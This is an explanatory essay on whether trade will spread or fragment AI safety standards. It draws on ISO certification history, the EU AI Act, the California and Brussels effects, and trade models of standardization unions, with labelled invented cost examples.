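# Whether International Trade Will Spread or Fragment AI Safety Standards

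## How a safety standard becomes a condition of trade

A standard is a published specification for a product, a process or a way of managing an organisation. Standards set the voltage of a power supply and the size of a shipping container, and since the 1980s they have also covered how firms control quality, limit pollution and protect information. Following a standard is voluntary in itself, but it becomes a condition of trade when someone with power over a market, usually a large customer or a government, refuses to buy or admit goods that don't meet it. Standards bodies, legislators and AI developers have begun to write specifications for the safety of artificial intelligence. Whether trade will spread these between countries depends a good deal on systems that governments and firms built for other goods.

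### Standards, regulations and proof

Trade law distinguishes voluntary standards from technical regulations, which are product requirements that a government makes compulsory. A product that fails a technical regulation may not enter the market, according to *Technical Regulations*, a guide for traders from the Lao Trade Portal. One that falls short of a voluntary standard may still enter, though customers may choose not to buy it.

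Someone also has to show that the product meets the requirement, a step called conformity assessment. The US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* lists several forms of it, from a laboratory test or an outside audit down to the supplier's own signed declaration. For an exporter, the form of proof can matter as much as the requirement. Even if two countries have identical requirements, an exporter may have to pay for testing twice if neither accepts the other's tests.

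Suppose a brake hose manufacturer in Thailand wants to sell to a car assembler in Germany. A technical standard sets the pressure a hose must withstand, and a laboratory can test a few samples by pumping fluid into them until they burst. But the assembler will buy thousands of hoses and wants some assurance that the rest will resemble the samples, so it also asks for a certificate under ISO 9001, a standard for quality management. The Thai firm may pay a consultant to help it prepare. It then hires a separate company, called a certification body, whose auditor reads the firm's written procedures and checks on the factory floor whether the staff follow them. If they do, the certification body issues a certificate stating that the firm meets the standard.

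Accreditation is meant to reassure the German buyer, who has probably never heard of this auditor. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, inspects certification bodies, sits in on some of their audits and confirms that they are competent. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another and then accept one another's work, a principle UKAS sums up as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation has run the worldwide mutual recognition arrangement, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2025), a notice from IAF, one of the two bodies it replaced.

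That is the aim, but the system has some weaknesses. Accreditation is not compulsory, so an exporter can hold a certificate from an auditor that no accreditation body has checked. Firms also choose and hire their own auditors. The recognition arrangement is between accreditation bodies, not governments, so a state that wants to rely on it has to say so in its own rules. This is why the IAF notice urges regulators to prepare to refer to the arrangement in their laws.

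### ISO and its two famous standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in Geneva, is a non-profit body whose members are national standards organisations, such as the British Standards Institution. It cannot force anyone to follow its standards. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Frequent Questions About Environmental Management Systems* describes how each member country works out a position on a draft, negotiates with the others and votes. ISO sells the finished standard but does not audit firms or issue certificates, so a firm that calls itself "ISO certified" holds a certificate from another company for meeting a standard that ISO published.

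Most ISO standards are technical, and a physical test of the product shows whether it complies. But the ISO 9000 family (1987, for quality) and ISO 14001 (1996, for the environment) are management system standards, which cover how a firm organises, documents and reviews its work.

ISO 9000 and ISO 14001 both grew out of problems of trade. *Management Systems Standards* (Castka and Corbett, 2013), a review of the research, traces ISO 9000 to the 1980s, when large manufacturers such as Ford and Toyota moved from inspecting incoming parts to inspecting how their suppliers worked. A supplier with several customers then went through several audits and had to keep separate documents for each. ISO 9000, which drew on a British standard and US military specifications, replaced these with one set of requirements and one outside audit. ISO 14001 grew out of world trade talks, during which some people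 feared that free trade would lead firms to move their dirtiest operations to countries with lax environmental rules. Common regulation by governments was not feasible, and the standards community saw an opportunity to offer a non-governmental substitute.

ISO 9001 is the document in the family that auditors certify against. ISO (2015) groups its requirements under seven headings, which run from the firm's context and leadership to performance evaluation and improvement. Managers must find out what customers and the law require, set quality objectives, assign responsibilities, train staff, write down the important procedures, measure results and correct what goes wrong. ISO 14001 requires a similar cycle. The firm adopts a policy that commits it to prevent pollution, obey the law and keep improving. It identifies everything it does that could significantly affect the environment, including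 activities that no law regulates, and sets targets. Then it trains staff, measures results, audits itself, makes corrections and reports to top management for review.

Neither text sets a minimum standard for results. ISO 14001 contains no emissions limits and, according to the EPA page, no prescribed standards of performance, so two chemical works with very different discharges can both hold the certificate. Castka and Corbett explain that a text cannot be specific if it has to suit both steel mills and sandwich shops. An auditor checks a firm's procedures rather than its output, on the assumption that a firm that follows sound written procedures will mostly produce good output.

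ISO published new editions of both standards in 2026. ISO writes that performance, rather than process, becomes "the defining measure" in the new ISO 14001. *ISO 14001 revision*, by the large certification company DNV, describes a smaller change, in which the drafters set out to clarify existing requirements and limit new ones. DNV's account fits better with ISO's own remark that systems already in place remain valid.

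Researchers have studied ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 more than almost any other management practice, chiefly because adoption leaves a record. A certificate has a date, a place and an outside verifier, whereas researchers who want to know whether a factory uses "lean production" have to ask it and decide whether to believe the answer. By the end of 2013, Castka and Corbett could find 2,836 articles on ISO 9000, ISO 14000 and related standards. Researchers also have many adopters to study. In 2012, more than 1.1 million organisations in over 180 countries held ISO 9001 certificates, and over 280,000 held ISO 14001. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of later figures, reports 1,474,118 valid certificates for ISO 9001 and 676,232 for ISO 14001.

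The same summary gives only 837,978 ISO 9001 certificates for 2023. A jump of three quarters in one year more likely reflects a change in who reported than a rush to certify, so these counts need some care. Castka and Corbett also point out that little is formally known about the earliest years, when a few big firms or governments could have had an outsize influence on where the standards went next. This makes it harder to draw lessons for AI, where standards are at that stage now.

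### Three routes into a market

A safety standard most simply becomes a condition of trade when a foreign buyer writes it into a contract. ISO lists supplier approval, government tenders and international partnerships among the situations in which people ask for an ISO 9001 certificate. Environmental management systems spread partly in the same way. Around 2000, when only about 950 US facilities held ISO 14001 certificates, STERC, a US environmental resource centre for industry, reported that several major businesses had already set deadlines for all their suppliers to adopt such a system. Training material from North Carolina DEQ, the state environment agency, notes that some buyers accept suppliers that implement ISO 14001 without certification, while others insist on a certificate. Buyers can impose these requirements without legislation. The requirements reach as far as the buyer's purchasing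 power, and perhaps further, since a supplier under pressure can pass the same demand on to its own suppliers.

An importing state, unlike a single buyer, can close its whole market to products that don't meet its requirements. It can write those requirements into law or have the law refer to an existing voluntary standard, which makes the standard binding. The European Union often uses a looser link. The law sets broad requirements, European standards bodies write a detailed "harmonised standard", and a firm that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. In theory a firm can prove compliance some other way, but most will find it cheaper and less risky to follow the standard.

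Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), member states must use relevant international standards as the basis for their technical regulations, except where those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health. Smaller trade agreements can repeat this duty. The agreement between the EU and Canada, whose text appears in Lewik's *Incorporation of the TBT Agreement*, incorporates whole articles of the TBT Agreement and makes some of them subject to its own dispute procedure. Both treaties bind the governments that make the rules and place no duty on the maker of brake hoses. But an ISO standard that was optional when published becomes the expected starting point for the laws of every WTO member. This gives governments and firms a strong motive to get their preferences into the standard early.

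The routes often overlap. A government that asks for a certificate in a public tender is a buyer with a state's budget, and a law that covers importers soon leads them to add clauses to their contracts with suppliers abroad.

### What counts as an AI safety standard

At the end of 2026 the phrase "AI safety standard" covers a mixed collection, and only part of it meets the definition given above.

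The clearest case is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It applies the pattern of ISO 9001 to organisations that develop or use AI, and outside auditors can certify that they meet it. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, stresses that the standard governs an organisation's processes, not whether a particular system may go on the market. The definition of unacceptable risk has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or a law.

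The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. It mostly classifies AI by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The next category is high-risk systems, followed by systems with only transparency duties. The Act leaves all other systems largely unregulated.

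Most of the obligations apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in a product EU law already regulates, as in robot-assisted surgery, and AI used for certain listed purposes, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or assessing loan applicants. The provider of such a system must run a risk-management process, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, inform the organisations that will use the system, make human oversight possible, and ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must also undergo a conformity assessment and be monitored once it is in use. After a postponement in 2026, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

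A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that these rules are based on what a model can do, because nobody can list in advance what people will use it for. Providers must generally document their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These duties have applied since August 2025. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

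Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards that are meant to fill in the high-risk requirements. The Act does not specify how accurate a system for sorting job applications has to be, and whoever meets the figure or procedure chosen in the standards will be presumed to comply. This gives some merit to a complaint about secrecy in the drafting. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, pressed the Commission for more openness about how the drafting bodies work. A firm cannot simply offer its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead, since, as Dhiman argues, voluntary certification and legal conformity are not interchangeable.

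The last type is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer of the most advanced models sets out its own rules. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help in building a biological weapon, and specifies which tests and safeguards apply as a model approaches them. These frameworks are standards only in a loose sense, because each company writes its own and can rewrite it, and two companies may set different thresholds.

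Yet the frameworks try to specify what a model may be able to do before its developer must act. They limit a product, as the burst test on the brake hose does, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO 9001, covers how an organisation is managed. A policy paper on government testing institutes, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), found that standards bodies had worked mainly on terminology, were turning to process and management, and had much less to offer on measuring and testing models. This is partly because laboratories know how to burst a hose but have no comparable agreement on how to show that a model cannot help to make a weapon. Standards are also slow to change, since ISO usually revises one about every five years.

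For this reason, the history of ISO 9000 and ISO 14001 is most relevant to AI management standards. If governments set limits on the models themselves, past disputes over product regulations are probably a better guide.

### Spread, cost and practice

Finding out whether a standard spreads mostly means counting certificates, laws and contract clauses in each country, and then working out whether trade was the cause.

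Compliance costs affect exporters unequally. A supplier with five foreign customers saves money when one audit replaces five. For a workshop that exports a little to one of those customers, the same audit may cost more than the trade is worth and lead it to stop exporting. A standard can therefore spread widely while shifting trade towards firms and countries that can comply cheaply, and a world map of certificates would not show that shift.

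A certificate does little to show whether a standard has changed how a firm works. The firm may rebuild its work around the standard, or it may write the manual, pass the audit and carry on as before, which researchers call symbolic adoption. The certificate looks the same in either case. Critics have said for decades that ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 are adopted symbolically. Testing that claim requires evidence on defects, emissions or accidents. For AI, it requires evidence on what developers do when a model fails a safety test shortly before its release.

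## The view that trade spreads higher standards

A government that tightens its rules on AI may fear a race to the bottom, in which developers move somewhere more lenient and other governments keep their own rules weak to attract them. Potoski and Prakash (2004), in *Regulatory Convergence in Nongovernmental Regimes?*, describe how this would work for pollution. A multinational company threatens to leave a country with strict regulations. The threat is believable because capital is easy to move, so the government relaxes its rules, possibly without the company ever moving. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, warns that countries competing for AI developers could come under the same pressure, with risks ranging from biased systems to threats to human life.

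People who think trade spreads higher standards agree that companies dislike costly rules, but point out that companies also dislike losing rich customers and making a different product for every country. If a company wants to avoid those problems more than it wants to avoid the costly rules, it will build to the strictest rules it faces and sell that product everywhere.

### Vogel and the California effect

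The political scientist David Vogel based this argument on car emission limits in *Trading up* (1995). California has had the strictest limits in the United States since the early 1970s. No large carmaker wants to lose sales there, and designing a car is so expensive that making one cleaner model for every market can cost less than making two different ones. A carmaker that already meets the strict limits also has a reason to want them adopted elsewhere, because rivals that don't yet meet them would have to pay to comply. Vogel called this pressure toward stricter standards the California effect.

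Later studies of car emissions support this view. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, tracked the adoption of emission standards in 129 countries over twenty years and found a race to the top among poor countries as well as rich ones. Saikawa attributes this to pressure from importing countries. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found that developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter markets tend to have stricter standards at home.

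Cars are a favourable case, however, because the limit applies to the product itself, and the product crosses borders. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked instead at what US states spent on reducing pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994, and found that California played at best a minor role. This is roughly what one would expect, since how much a factory pollutes does not change the goods it sells in California.

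Even without a California effect, races to the bottom seem to be uncommon. Potoski and Prakash explain that environmental costs alone seldom decide where a multinational invests. Operating differently in each country is expensive, and a disaster at a foreign plant, such as the one at Bhopal, India, can bring heavy liability. Cihon accepts that such races are rare but thinks that AI might be an exception, because governments and companies have so much more to gain from AI.

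### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), applied this reasoning to the world market, with the EU in California's place. As Greenleaf points out in *EU AI Act*, people now use "Brussels effect" for almost any European influence on foreign rules, including European laws that apply directly abroad and foreign laws that copy European ones. Bradford's main mechanism is narrower, in that companies accept EU rules to sell to Europeans and then apply them in other countries because it is profitable.

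Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions that must all hold for a government's standards to spread abroad. The government needs a large consumer market, the institutions to regulate it and the political will to make strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away (an "inelastic target"). Companies must also find it impossible or unprofitable to divide their production between markets. A chatbot that a developer runs from its own data centres and sells by subscription around the world meets some of these conditions better than others.

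The EU market is probably large enough to keep most big developers in it. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) put it at no less than 15% of the world market for AI, based on estimates from AI spending, software sales and GDP. A developer that leaves gives up this revenue and saves nothing on training, because the model costs the same to train either way. For EU rules to spread, the companies must also sell in other regions. Siegmann and Anderljung note that EU rules on chemicals spread because the industry is global, while rules on metals did not because most metals companies sell regionally. The big chatbot developers look much more like the chemicals companies, since they sell across many regions.

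Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, points to the Act's fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) reports that the Commission's AI Office has hired legal and technical experts. Enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a less encouraging precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where several US technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. Poor drafting can also weaken the Brussels Effect by making compliance needlessly expensive. The first draft of the AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible.

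EU rules can spread through trade only if they are stricter than foreign rules in at least some respect, since otherwise companies have no higher standard to apply abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to be stricter than the United States, though China had already gone further on recommendation algorithms. Bradford makes the stronger claim that, when the conditions hold, "the more stringent regulator prevails". But Bradford also observes that companies do not apply China's stricter rules on online speech worldwide, because people elsewhere find them unacceptable. Strictness therefore helps a rule spread only where foreign customers accept the result and foreign law allows it, since no single version of a product can satisfy two countries that make contradictory demands.

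Bradford describes consumers as inelastic because they mostly stay where they are, whereas capital can leave. Consumers will not emigrate to get a better chatbot, and the AI Act covers foreign providers when people in the EU use their systems' output. Business customers can move more easily. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a manufacturer might build its next plant elsewhere if the rules for AI in machinery became too burdensome, and they expect research to leave if the law restricts research itself. Rules about selling models to Europeans therefore meet the inelasticity condition fairly well, but rules about doing AI research in Europe do not, and could cause the relocation that people fear from a race to the bottom.

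Bradford gives the most weight to non-divisibility. It can be legal, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete in one country and abandon in another. It can also be technical, as when engineers build privacy protections into a product's design, or economic, when a second version is possible but would sacrifice economies of scale. Some companies that could divide their products prefer not to, because they want a single brand or do not want to suggest that they care less about customers outside Europe.

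Non-divisibility holds for only some AI rules, depending on what each rule makes the developer change. A developer can tell roughly where users are from their internet addresses and switch a feature off for some of them. The Brussels Times article, which is favourable to the Brussels Effect, acknowledges that some US firms answered earlier EU rules with Europe-only versions of their services. But a developer cannot switch off a change to a model's training this way, and would have to maintain a second model instead.

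### One version, two versions or none

Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "fork" for the point at which a compliant version of a product separates from the original. Tesla forked late when it complied with a 2018 revision of European rules on driver assistance. It used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe and left cars elsewhere unchanged. A requirement for more representative training data could force an early fork, since the developer might have to collect new data and retrain the system. Making two versions is usually expensive when the fork is early, which gives the developer a reason to sell the compliant version everywhere.

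Suppose a developer earns a profit of $100 million a year in a strict market before a new rule arrives, and complying there costs $30 million a year. The developer can sell one version worldwide, which adds the cost of applying the rule in other countries, including the value of any sales it loses there. It can sell two versions, which adds the cost of maintaining the second. Or it can leave the strict market and lose the $100 million profit.

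| Invented case | One version worldwide | Two versions | Profit lost by leaving | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened training data, large market | 30 + 10 = 40 | 30 + 50 = 80 | 100 | One version |
| Human reviewers, large market | 30 + 60 = 90 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 100 | Two versions |
| Screened training data, small market | 30 + 10 = 40 | 30 + 50 = 80 | 25 | Withdrawal |
| Very costly data rule, large market | 110 + 10 = 120 | 110 + 50 = 160 | 100 | Withdrawal |

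The screening rule requires the developer to remove dangerous material from its training data. Selling the screened model everywhere then adds only 10 to its costs, while also keeping an unscreened model would add 50. The reviewer rule requires people to check certain outputs. The cost of review rises with the number of users, so applying the rule worldwide adds 60, while reviewing only the strict market's outputs adds 5. In the last two cases, even the cheaper way of complying costs more than the market is worth.

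In general, a developer stays in a market if the profit at stake exceeds the basic cost of compliance plus the extra cost of either applying the rule worldwide or making a second version, whichever is lower. If it stays, it sells one version when applying the rule worldwide costs less, and two when making a second version costs less.

Profit in the strict market thus decides whether the developer stays, but whether the rule spreads depends on W and D. The developer pays F either way, so an expensive rule can spread as readily as a cheap one unless it drives the developer out. W tends to grow with the size of the rest of the world's market, but it shrinks, and may even become negative, if foreign customers regard compliance as a sign of quality.

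The answer can change as technology does. If developers learned to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, D in the first case might fall from 50 to 8. Two versions would then cost 38 against 40 for one, and the developer would apply the screening rule only where the law required it. Foreign laws can instead favor a single version, because each country that adopts the same rule turns part of W into a cost that the developer must pay anyway. For the reviewer rule, though, countries accounting for more than 55 of the 60 would have to adopt it before a single version became cheaper.

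### Which AI rules would spread

A few months before ChatGPT was released, Siegmann and Anderljung applied this kind of reasoning to the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They based their forecasts on economic logic and the history of other EU laws, because no AI company yet had to comply with the Act.

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident that EU standards would spread for AI in products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices. Manufacturers usually sell one device worldwide, and making a change for just one market would be very expensive if it required new safety studies. They were less sure about software for hiring and managing workers. Separate algorithms would be costly for an international platform such as LinkedIn, but the traits that predict success in a job may differ between regions, which gives some developers a reason to train separate models.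 They expected little spread for AI used in credit scoring, water and power supply, policing, courts or border control, because these markets are mostly regional.

The forecasts also differ between requirements for the same product. Risk management looked likely to spread because much of its cost comes at the start. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that has written documentation for European customers can give it to others at little cost. Tests of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity could spread if they led the developer to improve the underlying model. The spread of human oversight was more doubtful, for the same reason as with the reviewers in the invented example.

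A notice telling users they are talking to a chatbot costs companies little, whether they show it to everyone or only to Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it would spread if customers came to see disclosure as a sign of a trustworthy company. Under the rules on training data, a company that wanted a separate European version would often have to split it off early in development, which could encourage companies to follow the rules everywhere. But the draft also required developers to take account of where people would use the system. If regulators read this as a demand for training on European data, companies would have to build separate European models.

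General-purpose models were the most uncertain case. The original draft had no specific rules for them, and it was unclear whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a finished model, would be enough to comply. Besides the three options above, developers could stay in Europe but forbid customers to use the model for high-risk purposes. OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3, an earlier model, already ruled out applications that helped to decide who was eligible for credit, jobs or housing.

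Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to copy parts of the Act too, especially those that trade heavily with the EU. Bradford adds that EU laws are precise and available in many languages, which suits governments with small administrations. But there is little evidence that company compliance with EU rules has led to similar laws abroad, a step that is important in Vogel's account. Companies that comply with Californian or US federal rules have often lobbied for the same rules elsewhere, whereas Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU measure that had spread this way, a voluntary scheme for environmental management and auditing. Almada doubts that the AI Act will spread as far as the GDPR, partly because many countries lack the expertise to apply its more technical provisions, and partly because companies may lobby against rules they find too burdensome or can limit to a European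 version of their products.

### Cihon's case for international standards

While Bradford's mechanism starts with one powerful market, the one in Cihon's 2019 report starts with agreement among experts. Specialists would write AI standards at ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, or at IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standard, and existing institutions would then spread them to many markets at once.

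Cihon distinguishes standards that firms follow without enforcement from those that need it. Every maker of wireless equipment gains by using the same Wi-Fi protocol, so nobody has to police it. Pollution standards need enforcement because each firm saves money by ignoring them while others bear the harm. Many AI safety measures have the same problem, and Cihon looks to trade for some of the enforcement, through WTO rules, public tenders and supplier contracts. A multinational that has to comply in one large country may also lobby for similar laws in others. Cihon's example is the chemical company DuPont, which faced US restrictions on ozone-depleting chemicals and pressed for a global agreement that would bind its competitors too.

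The report also gave a reason to want common standards even among rivals. Laboratories that fear losing a race may cut corners on safety, partly because they cannot see what the others are doing. If they made credible public commitments to a shared standard, each would reveal something about its practices without having to publish its models.

Cihon cited two ISO standards as precedents. ISO's information security standard had nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries in 2017, and certification under ISO 14001 could cost more than $100,000 per facility. These figures show that firms will adopt a management standard widely and at some expense, but not that trade was the cause. Cihon also conceded that ISO 14001 had not solved larger environmental problems.

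When Cihon wrote, the ISO committee on AI had produced little, and leading laboratories that worried about the risks were notably absent from its work. Supporters of the argument can now point to ISO/IEC 42001 as a concrete example. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, similarly argues that shared standards can bridge the differences between national AI laws. They can do so only if regulators accept the same standard as evidence of compliance, and the EU does not accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as such evidence.

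### Product features and local use

None of these writers claims that trade spreads every rule. Trade usually doesn't spread bans, because a company that withdraws a product from the strict market has no compliant version to sell elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung allow for some exceptions. For example, a company might redesign a recommendation system worldwide to avoid violating a ban on manipulation, or a ban might make a product disreputable abroad.

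Rules about how people use a product locally are also hard to export. A developer of hiring software may add activity logs, clear instructions and a button for overruling the system, and ship them to every customer. Suppose European law also requires employers to have a trained person review each rejection. An employer in Texas would receive the same software but would not have to have anyone review rejections or use the button, so trade would spread the feature without the practice that makes it useful.

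Market access has even less influence on work that never reaches a customer. Cihon warned that market forces would not lead laboratories to adopt standards for basic research, because it has no buyers to ask for them. The same applies to a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own use.

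## The view that trade requirements divide markets and protect home firms

A developer can satisfy every market by building to the strictest rule only if meeting that rule also satisfies the others. Suppose one large market requires hiring software to be tested on local job applications, a second requires a government inspector to examine the model, and a third accepts certificates only from laboratories on its own territory. Meeting one of these rules does little to satisfy the others, so the developer has to comply with each separately or give up some of its customers. People who expect this outcome often suspect that the differences are deliberate, because they tend to favor domestic companies.

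### How a safety rule comes to favour home firms

A government can protect domestic companies without meaning to. Suppose it requires hiring software to pass a safety test before sale. Its officials need advice from people who know how the software works, and the easiest ones to find work for domestic companies. Those companies send staff to the drafting meetings and offer their own procedures as a first draft. A foreign company may have the right to comment, but to use it, the company has to know what the drafters are discussing. This is one reason the secrecy that the European Ombudsman criticised matters for trade.

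The finished rule then closely matches what the home companies already do, so they can comply with little extra work. A foreign company with equally safe software may have to redesign it, or at least rewrite its documents. It also has to prove that it complies, and the government approves mostly domestic testing laboratories because it can easily inspect them. The home company can use a laboratory in its own city, while the foreign company pays for translation and travel and may wait longer for testing.

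An official who wanted to keep foreign firms out would take the same steps as one who didn't, but would choose the details more carefully. The exporter pays the same either way and usually can't tell whether the official intended to keep it out.

*Standardization Policy and International Trade* (Gandal and Shy, 1996) describes a similar case with telephone equipment. The US federal government required only that equipment do "no harm to the network", but Chicago and Los Angeles also required manufacturers to follow the standards of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, and to have it test and certify the equipment. In Israel, the Ministry of Communications had to test all such equipment.

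However, national standards do not always reduce trade. OECD's *International Standards and Trade*, a review of the empirical research, found both positive and negative effects, which lends only qualified support to the common belief that national standards are barriers. Foreign sellers can learn from a published standard what buyers want, and the standard can give buyers a reason to trust an unfamiliar product.

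For the most capable AI models, home firms may also have less influence over the drafting than in the hiring example. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, points out that the AI Act leaves much of the detail for these models to codes of practice, which AI companies help write with officials, academics and civil society groups. Most of the companies with the relevant expertise are not European.

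### When two countries gain by excluding a third

A rule that protects a company usually hurts its customers. Gandal and Shy built a model to find out why a government that cares about both would want such a rule. The model has three countries with one firm each, and each firm makes its product to its own country's standard. The standards differ, but none is better than another. Buyers have different tastes, and a product is worth less to a buyer the further it is from that buyer's ideal.

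Each government first decides whether to recognise foreign standards. If it does not, foreign firms pay a conversion cost on every unit they sell in that country. This cost can represent redesign or testing and certification. The firms then set their prices. Each government tries to maximise the welfare of its own buyers plus its firm's profits from all three countries.

This example puts invented figures into the model's formulas. Each country has three million buyers, and production costs nothing. The three products are evenly spaced, one step apart, and buyers value a product €10 less if it is one step from their ideal. If every country recognises every standard, each firm charges €10 and sells a million units in each country.

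Suppose conversion costs €15 a unit and country A alone stops recognising foreign standards. Foreign firms have to charge more, so A's firm can raise its price to €16 and still sell 1.6 million units at home. Its profit rises by €15.6 million. But A's buyers lose €28.2 million, because they pay higher prices and more of them settle for a product they like less. A government that counts both will keep recognising foreign standards.

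The result changes if A and B form what Gandal and Shy call a standardization union, in which they recognise each other's standards and jointly refuse to recognise C's. A's firm gains an advantage over C's firm in two markets, worth €13.8 million in total. A's buyers lose only €13.2 million, since B's product still reaches them without the conversion cost. A and B each gain €0.6 million overall, while C loses €16.8 million, so the three countries together are worse off.

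In general, if c is the conversion cost and τ is the value a buyer loses per step (€10 here), each member's net gain in millions of euros is 4c²/(25τ) − c/5. This is positive once c exceeds 1.25τ, or €12.50 in the example. The full set of results is as follows:

| Conversion cost per unit | If unions are impossible | If two countries can form a union | Effect of allowing unions on world welfare |
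|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25τ | All recognise all standards | No union forms | None |
| 1.25τ to about 2.14τ | All recognise all standards | Two countries refuse the third's standard | Falls |
| Above 2.5τ | Nobody recognises foreign standards and trade stops | Two countries trade with each other | Rises |

Between 2.14τ and 2.5τ, the firms' prices do not settle when a union exists, which Gandal and Shy treat as a technicality.

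Whether a union does harm therefore depends on what it replaces, which is open trade among three countries at moderate costs and no trade at all at very high costs. If the countries differ in size, the two largest form the union. The excluded country does best by continuing to recognise the others' standards, because retaliation would mostly hurt its own buyers.

The exclusion also depends on the members binding each other to a common policy. If A and B could each decide separately about C's standard, both would recognise it. Gandal and Shy compare their unions to the European standards bodies, which serve a common rulebook. They also note that a government that puts enough weight on its own firm's profits may refuse recognition even without a partner, and even at costs where recognition would be better for the country.

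The published version of the model, Gandal and Shy (2001), adds network effects. *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects* (Gandal 2002) explains that a network effect exists when a product becomes more useful to each buyer as more people buy compatible products. Gandal and Shy find that when these effects are significant, all countries recognise all standards and no union forms. Telephones have strong network effects, but AI applications may not, since Crum describes them as plug-ins that users can easily swap. If so, AI lacks one of the forces that would keep markets open.

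The trade model cannot show whether excluding an unsafe product is worth the cost, because it treats all standards as equally safe. It also assumes that foreign firms bear a cost for every unit they sell. An AI safety test costs roughly the same however many customers the AI system has, so the developer's size matters much more than it does in the trade model.

### Three markets and three tests

Suppose markets A, B and C each require their own safety test, which costs $2 million per model. A large developer earns $300 million a year in each market before testing costs. A small developer based in A earns $6 million there, $2.5 million in B and $1 million in C. These figures are invented, and the table gives them in millions of dollars.

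| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before testing (A + B + C) | 300 + 300 + 300 | 6 + 2.5 + 1 |
| **Separate tests:** markets served | A, B and C | A and B |
| Cost of testing | 6 | 4 |
| Profit after testing | 894 | 4.5 |
| **Mutual recognition:** markets served | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Cost of testing | 2 | 2 |
| Profit after testing | 898 | 7.5 |

When each market requires its own test, the large developer spends less than 1% of its profit on testing. The small developer spends almost half and stays out of market C, where the test would cost twice what the developer could earn there. If the three markets recognise one another's tests, the large developer's profit rises by under half a percent and the small developer's rises by two thirds.

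The large developer pays three times, but it also has one fewer competitor in C. Fragmentation can therefore protect large firms from small ones, wherever they are based. Economists have measured a related kind of trade loss from the spread of ISO 9000.

If B's laboratories are careless, mutual recognition lets a developer pass an easy test in B and then sell its model in all three markets. A and C would need a way to check B's laboratories, as accreditation bodies try to do when they evaluate one another.

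### Who makes this argument about AI

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank concerned with US competitiveness, argues that the AI Act burdens mainly American companies. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) reports that US chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Of the 12 developers that have probably crossed this threshold, seven are American and one is European.

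Nagrath also objects to fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and its projected annual revenue from AI was $13 billion, so a fine could far exceed what the company makes from the product at fault. Chinese chatbots have 0.03% of European traffic, so the companies behind them face little of this burden. Nagrath fears that these companies will put the money they save into research and new markets.

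The market figures are good evidence that US firms will pay most of the cost of compliance, but weaker evidence of protection, since any rule on chatbots would fall mostly on the companies that supply nearly all chatbots. A European company of Microsoft's size would face the same maximum fine. Most violations also carry a ceiling below 7%, which Crum puts at €15 million or 3% of turnover. The computing threshold looks more like protection because it exempts nearly every European developer from the strictest duties, though it also exempts small American developers.

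*Rules of the Road* (2023), by the technology trade group CCIA, makes the accusation more directly. It argues that Europe, lacking large AI companies of its own, has turned to rules that appear aimed partly at "blunting competitive challenges". This claim is mainly an inference about motive, and it predates the final AI Act. The group makes a stronger point about small firms, which it thinks could find the burden of inconsistent national rules "insuperable".

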